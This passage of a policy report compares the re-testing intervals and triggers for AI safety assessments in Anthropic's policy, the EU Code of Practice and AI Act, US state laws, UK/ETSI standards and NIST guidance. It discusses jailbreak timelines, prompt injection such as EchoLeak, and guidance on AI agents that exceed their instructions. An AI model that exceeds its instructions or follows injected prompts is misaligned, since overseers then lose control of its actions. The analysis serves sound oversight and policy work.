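Critics regard this as a broken promise. thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. OpenAI has kept a similar freedom. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

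Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons originally covered models that could significantly help capable attackers, such as a moderately funded team with expert support. On 26 May 2026, two weeks before releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company narrowed the threshold to models that can substitute for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that, according to the August Risk Report, Anthropic's models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one, which would have required Anthropic to extend its protections to a wider range of uses.

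Anthropic says the new wording better fits the danger it has in mind. That may be true, since "significantly help" could apply to a good search engine. But it is hard for outsiders to take the company's word for a change made shortly before a major release. It was also one of several changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) groups the policy changes since the previous report under five headings, two of which concern thresholds.

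The main argument for this flexibility is that detailed rules go out of date because the field changes quickly. Anthropic found that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that nobody could reliably forecast how much safety margin to leave between a current model and the next threshold. It has also redefined its threshold for automated AI research twice since February because the original wording was ambiguous. A company bound to its 2023 rules would be spending time on poor tests. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

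These arguments support changing the tests more than changing the threshold for failure. A company can adopt a better jailbreak test every month and still keep the same limit on acceptable harm. When it needs a new threshold, it could report results under both the old and the new one for at least one cycle. The August report came close to this by acknowledging that the models may give significant help.

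The argument against short intervals has also weakened. In 2024, a full assessment every three months took too much of Anthropic's staff time. Its automated system can now search for jailbreaks in two days, so monthly tests would take about 24 days of running time a year, though staff would still have to check the results. A full Risk Report takes far more work, but the company could publish the monthly results without waiting for one.

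A fixed re-testing date also helps when a company fails to notice that a trigger has occurred. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic acknowledged in a document for investors that it had not always immediately recognised a significant acceleration in its model development and might not do so in time in future. The company is considering another change to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its models.

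Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Anthropic is delaying the development of new models by six weeks and will review the delay in January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. He has not named a test result that would decide this, so the January decision will again depend on the company's own judgement.

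## Review duties in law and technical standards

Laws and technical standards can set review dates that a company can't move, unlike the dates in its own policy. But some require a new assessment only when the system changes, and in several of the earlier cases only the attacks had changed.

The European Union has the most detailed rules on timing. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them, and to reduce systemic risks such as large-scale cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The Act doesn't set testing intervals. Those are in the safety and security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Developers can sign the Code and use it to show that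 they comply with the Act, or they can show compliance in another way.

### Intervals and triggers in the EU Code

Signatories keep a Framework describing how they manage systemic risk across all their models, and Model Reports explaining why the risks of particular models are acceptable. They send both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.

A signatory to the Code must assess, at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, whether its Framework still suits its models and whether its staff have followed it. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months. It must carry out a review sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the Framework or the case that a model's risks are acceptable.

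| Event | What the signatory must review | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It changes a model on the market, for instance through more training, new tools or more computing power per answer | The model's risks and its Model Report | Before the changed model goes on the market |
| People use the model in new ways or build it into new systems | The same | A "reasonable amount of time" after learning of it |
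| A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one | The same | The same |
| Better tests or other developments suggest that the earlier assessment was wrong | The same | The same |
| A condition comes true that the signatory had listed as invalidating its case | The same | The same |
| Safeguards become much less effective, or are likely to | The Framework | No number of days |

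These grounds cover most of the changes that moved the estimates in earlier cases. However, they apply to the model's developer. A company that connects someone else's model to its email has no duties under the Code, even though the new connection may create most of the risk.

Signatories must also run lighter tests between full assessments. They choose the trigger points and justify them in the Framework. The Code suggests defining these points by time, computing power, user access or what the model's tools let it do. A developer could therefore schedule automated jailbreak tests for the day it opens a model to the public, even if its vetted customers already use the same model.

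The conditions that a signatory lists in advance could be the most useful trigger. Each Model Report must state the foreseeable conditions under which the argument for the model would no longer hold. Suppose a developer's argument depends on a finding that experts need 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak. It could list "anyone finds one in under 20 hours" as a condition. If a tester later finds one in 15 hours, the developer can't easily argue that the change is immaterial. But the Code doesn't require numbers here, so a developer could instead write "our safeguards weaken significantly", which leaves room to dispute whether the condition has been met. Outsiders may never learn how specific the conditions are, because signatories publish only summaries of their reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

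The Code sets fairly strong requirements for testing safeguards. Signatories' safeguards must be robust enough against jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, and the more a developer's case depends on them, the more thoroughly it must test them. The tests must match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. Samwald and colleagues also want signatories to consider how likely a safeguard's effectiveness is to change, which requires a forecast like the one in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

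### When only the attack is new

The six-month rule has three exceptions. A signatory can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the model is at least as safe as a reference model that meets the Code's conditions, or if the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month. Propensities are tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, and affordances are what the model's surroundings let it do, such as using a browser.

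The exception for unchanged models weakens the six-month rule where attacks are the main concern. If the time attackers need for a jailbreak halves every two months, one that takes 80 hours today would take 10 in six months. A developer that hasn't changed the model in that time could argue that no scheduled update is necessary. The AI Office could reply that an appendix lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of systemic risk. But the list doesn't separate affordances from other sources of risk, so the developer could dispute whether a new jailbreak changes an affordance.

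The exception for safe models has a different weakness because one of its conditions is that a model score no higher than the reference model on simple benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute found that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a model resists attack. The Code partly compensates by also excluding models with known differences in safeguards that would materially raise the risk. If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or do the full assessment it had skipped.

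The six-month rule also stops applying to older models once they are no longer among a developer's most capable. A company could sell a cheap model for years without a scheduled update to the model's report, while attackers accumulate jailbreaks for it.

In all these cases, the developer must still review the model if it has reasonable grounds to think its case no longer holds. The Code makes the developer more likely to learn of such grounds. Signatories must monitor their models after release, and the Code suggests using bug bounties, public leaderboards and online forums to do so. They must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the safe-model exception. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay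 publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are much better than the non-disclosure agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticised, though signatories still select the evaluators.

A signatory that learns of a new attack has no fixed deadline for updating its report, only a "reasonable amount of time", and then has five business days to send the finished version to the AI Office. The signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The deadlines are much stricter once harm has occurred. A signatory normally has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. There is no comparable deadline for a jailbreak reported before anyone has misused it, although a quick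 fix would prevent the most harm at that stage.

The developer is also the first to decide whether an attack is serious enough. Under the Code, a dispute like the one over Fable 5 would probably depend on how the word "materially" is interpreted. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the Code doesn't fully protect a developer, because following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A developer that opts out of a chapter can't use the Code to demonstrate compliance with that chapter's duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

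One provision of the Code takes account of what attackers can already get. It exempts a developer from the Code's measures against theft of a model if at least one open-weight model is more capable, since a thief could download the better model for free. Each stronger open release can therefore remove this duty for more closed models. The exemption makes sense for theft, but as with gpt-oss, comparing a model with those already available can hide a growing total risk.

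### The objection to six-monthly reports

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025), an industry paper on the Code's second draft, objected to six-monthly reports on whether a Framework was adequate and whether the company had followed it. It called them "not risk-based" and argued that they would divert safety engineers into writing redundant documents. The paper names no author, but an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), shows that it came from Microsoft, whose German subsidiary sent it to the economy ministry on 10 February 2025. The draft dates from 19 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

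Microsoft wanted companies to report when a model's risk had changed substantially. This would save work while risk was stable, but it depends entirely on the company noticing, and Anthropic has admitted that it doesn't always notice such changes immediately.

The final Code moved closer to Microsoft's position. Signatories now assess every 12 months whether their Framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. The six-month interval applies to Model Reports, with the exceptions described above. The Code also lets signatories reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, which should prevent much of the redundant work that Microsoft feared.

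The remaining burden is considerable. The Code considers 20 business days appropriate for designing, running and analysing most evaluations. If a developer repeated all of them twice a year, they would take 40 of about 250 working days. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, judged in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that big companies could mostly manage even the most demanding requirements. The experts who led the drafting assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. But the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the drafters warned that hundreds of models might pass this threshold within a few years.

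The chapter doesn't explain why its drafters chose six months. In a statement that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommend that the Commission review the Code itself at regular intervals, such as every two years, to make the rules more predictable for companies. Predictability is also a reason for regular Model Reports, but the statement doesn't make that argument. Two years is a long time between versions of AI rules, and the drafters would allow emergency updates only in very rare cases. They would have the AI Office issue guidance in between. The Code also requires "state-of-the-art" tests in many places, so developers should have to adopt better attack methods before its next version.

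Companies continued to complain about reporting after the second draft. For the third, the drafters dropped numerical performance indicators and "sharpened the reporting Commitments", according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve European digital associations called the result too cumbersome. In its comments on this draft, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft doesn't repeat the objection to six-monthly reports. It concentrates on other duties, and asks to remove the reporting of near misses because it found the term unclear. The final Code still treats a near miss as a reason to update a Model Report. This seems right for attacks, since a jailbreak that testers find before criminals do is close to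 a near miss, and developers can learn from it with much less harm than from an incident.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate, binding rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores people for credit or acts as a safety component in a medical device. The rules apply to the finished system. Providers must comply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for products that already have their own safety laws. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force in July 2026.

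Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. Providers must include suitable measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to fool the model, and attacks on confidential information. The article sets no success rate or test interval, so what providers must do depends largely on how technical standards define "appropriate".

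Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is either an unplanned change that affects whether the system meets the requirements or a change to its intended purpose. A new attack on an unchanged system, however effective, is not a modification, so it doesn't trigger a new assessment.

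A newly published attack can trigger duties under the EU AI Act even if nobody has altered the system. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as people use it, and to check that it still meets the requirements. If the attack fools a hiring system that previously resisted all known attacks, the system may no longer meet Article 15. Once the provider has reason to think so, Article 20 requires it to correct the problem immediately, or to withdraw, disable or recall the system. But the provider can only respond if it knows about the attack, and ordinary performance data may not reveal it. When a hiring system accepts a manipulated application, it records one more successful candidate, and its accuracy figures hardly change.

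Although the attack didn't require a new conformity assessment, the fix may. Retraining the model counts as a substantial modification if it affects compliance and is done in a way the provider hadn't planned. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count if the provider described them in its original assessment. Companies can therefore avoid a full assessment every month, but planned retraining can weaken a system too, as *REPLICANT* found for a malware detector. A provider that plans to retrain regularly should therefore also plan an adaptive test of each new version.

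Systems certified by an outside body have an additional review cycle, because their certificates last at most four years for the listed uses and five for products with their own safety laws. But providers assess most of the listed uses themselves and don't need one of these certificates. Four years would also be a very long time between reviews of an attack estimate. Systems already in use when the rules start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though those that public authorities use must comply by a later deadline. An old, unchanged system could therefore be exempt from both the initial assessment and the monitoring duty, although it has had the longest time to attract attackers.

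### California and New York

Two American states have laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to review it at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, the developer must send the state a summary of risks from models it uses internally.

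SB 53 lets developers decide what triggers a new assessment, and doesn't require one when someone finds a new attack. A developer's framework must explain what would lead to an update, and a developer that fails to follow its published framework breaks the law and may have to pay up to $1 million per violation. For example, if a developer promised to run a new test within 30 days of any credible universal jailbreak, California could penalise it for missing the deadline, but couldn't penalise a competitor that had made no such promise. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

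New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now follows the Californian law closely. Both laws require an annual review, but New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. New York's penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, a jailbreak that has caused no harm would usually not count as an incident.

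An annual review can be far too slow to keep attack estimates current. In the 12 months before FAR.AI's tests of July 2026, AI companies replaced most of their leading models at least once. Both states also require only a review of the framework, so a company could confirm each year that its procedures are sound without repeating any attacks on its safeguards.

### Security standards in the UK and Europe

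Technical standards deal more with changes that engineers make. Under the British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, developers should treat a major update to an AI system as a new version and test its security again. ETSI, a European standards organisation, used the British code as the basis for a technical specification and then for a European standard, EN 304 223, which has the same rule.

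The rule prevents the common mistake of relying on last year's test report for a product that has changed a great deal. But a developer still has to decide which changes count as major. Turning off the reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast made it much easier to attack in Cisco's tests, but engineers would not call that a major update. Under both documents, developers should also reassess the threats when someone adds or changes a setting, which partly covers such cases.

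Under both documents, developers and operators should review their threat analysis regularly, which could catch a new attack on an unchanged system. Neither specifies how often. Both are voluntary, but a customer can make them binding by including them in a contract. A hospital buying an AI system could, for instance, require a new security test after every major update and at least every six months.

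### NIST's guidance and its overdue attack list

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary. It recommends that organisations evaluate how secure and resilient their systems are, track new risks, and decide how often to review their risk management. A bank that reviews monthly and a small shop that reviews yearly would both be following the framework. This flexibility suits guidance for every kind of organisation, but it gives a company no reason to review more often than it wants to.

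In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of more specific advice, the Cyber AI Profile, which combines the framework with NIST's general cybersecurity guidance. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains that the draft gives security tasks a priority from one to three.

In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. The practices include a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The agencies' main definition of an incident excludes prompt injection because they treat a hijacked agent as following the attacker's instructions. A company that relied only on this definition to decide when to reassess risk could overlook an attack like EchoLeak,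 so it needs a separate trigger for hijacking.

NIST (2025) also planned to update its attack taxonomy, written by Vassilev and colleagues, every year.

| Edition | Date | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Early draft | October 2019 | |
| New public draft | 8 March 2023 | About 41 months |
| First final edition | 4 January 2024 | About 10 months |
| Second final edition | 24 March 2025 | Almost 15 months |

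In mid-November 2026, almost 20 months after the second final edition was published, NIST's page for it listed no successor. The next annual update was about eight months overdue. NIST had made small corrections to the edition. It replaced the file in April 2025 to update the authors' affiliations, among other things, and reported an error two months later.

The delay matters more for the taxonomy's overview of defences than for its categories. Evasion, poisoning and prompt injection are still sensible categories, but the overview predates the public disclosure of EchoLeak and the re-tests published by Nasr and colleagues. A year can change such a document a lot. The 2025 edition added a section on AI agents and a longer list of prompt-injection techniques, as SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* (2025) reports. A company that uses the taxonomy as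 a checklist should therefore add newer attacks itself. NIST's experience also suggests that an annual cycle is hard to keep when no law requires it and missing the date has no consequences.

### The rules compared

The table lists the main duties and recommendations. "New attack" means an attack on a system that nobody has changed.

| Rule | Interval | Triggers | Does a new attack require a review? | Enforceability |
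|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 12 months for the Framework, six for reports on the most capable models, with exceptions | Changes to the model or its use, incidents, near misses, weaker safeguards, outdated tests | Yes, if it materially undermines the developer's case | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with binding law |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Continuous monitoring; certificates, where needed, last four or five years | Substantial modification, or reason to think the system no longer complies | No new conformity assessment, but the provider must act if the system no longer complies | Binding, with fines |
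| California, SB 53 | 12 months for the framework | New or substantially modified models, plus the developer's own triggers | Only if the developer's framework includes it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 12 months for the framework | Similar to California's | Only if the developer's framework includes it | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | "Regular" reviews of threats | Major updates, new or changed settings | Only through the regular reviews | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
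| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | Only if the organisation's own process includes it | Voluntary |
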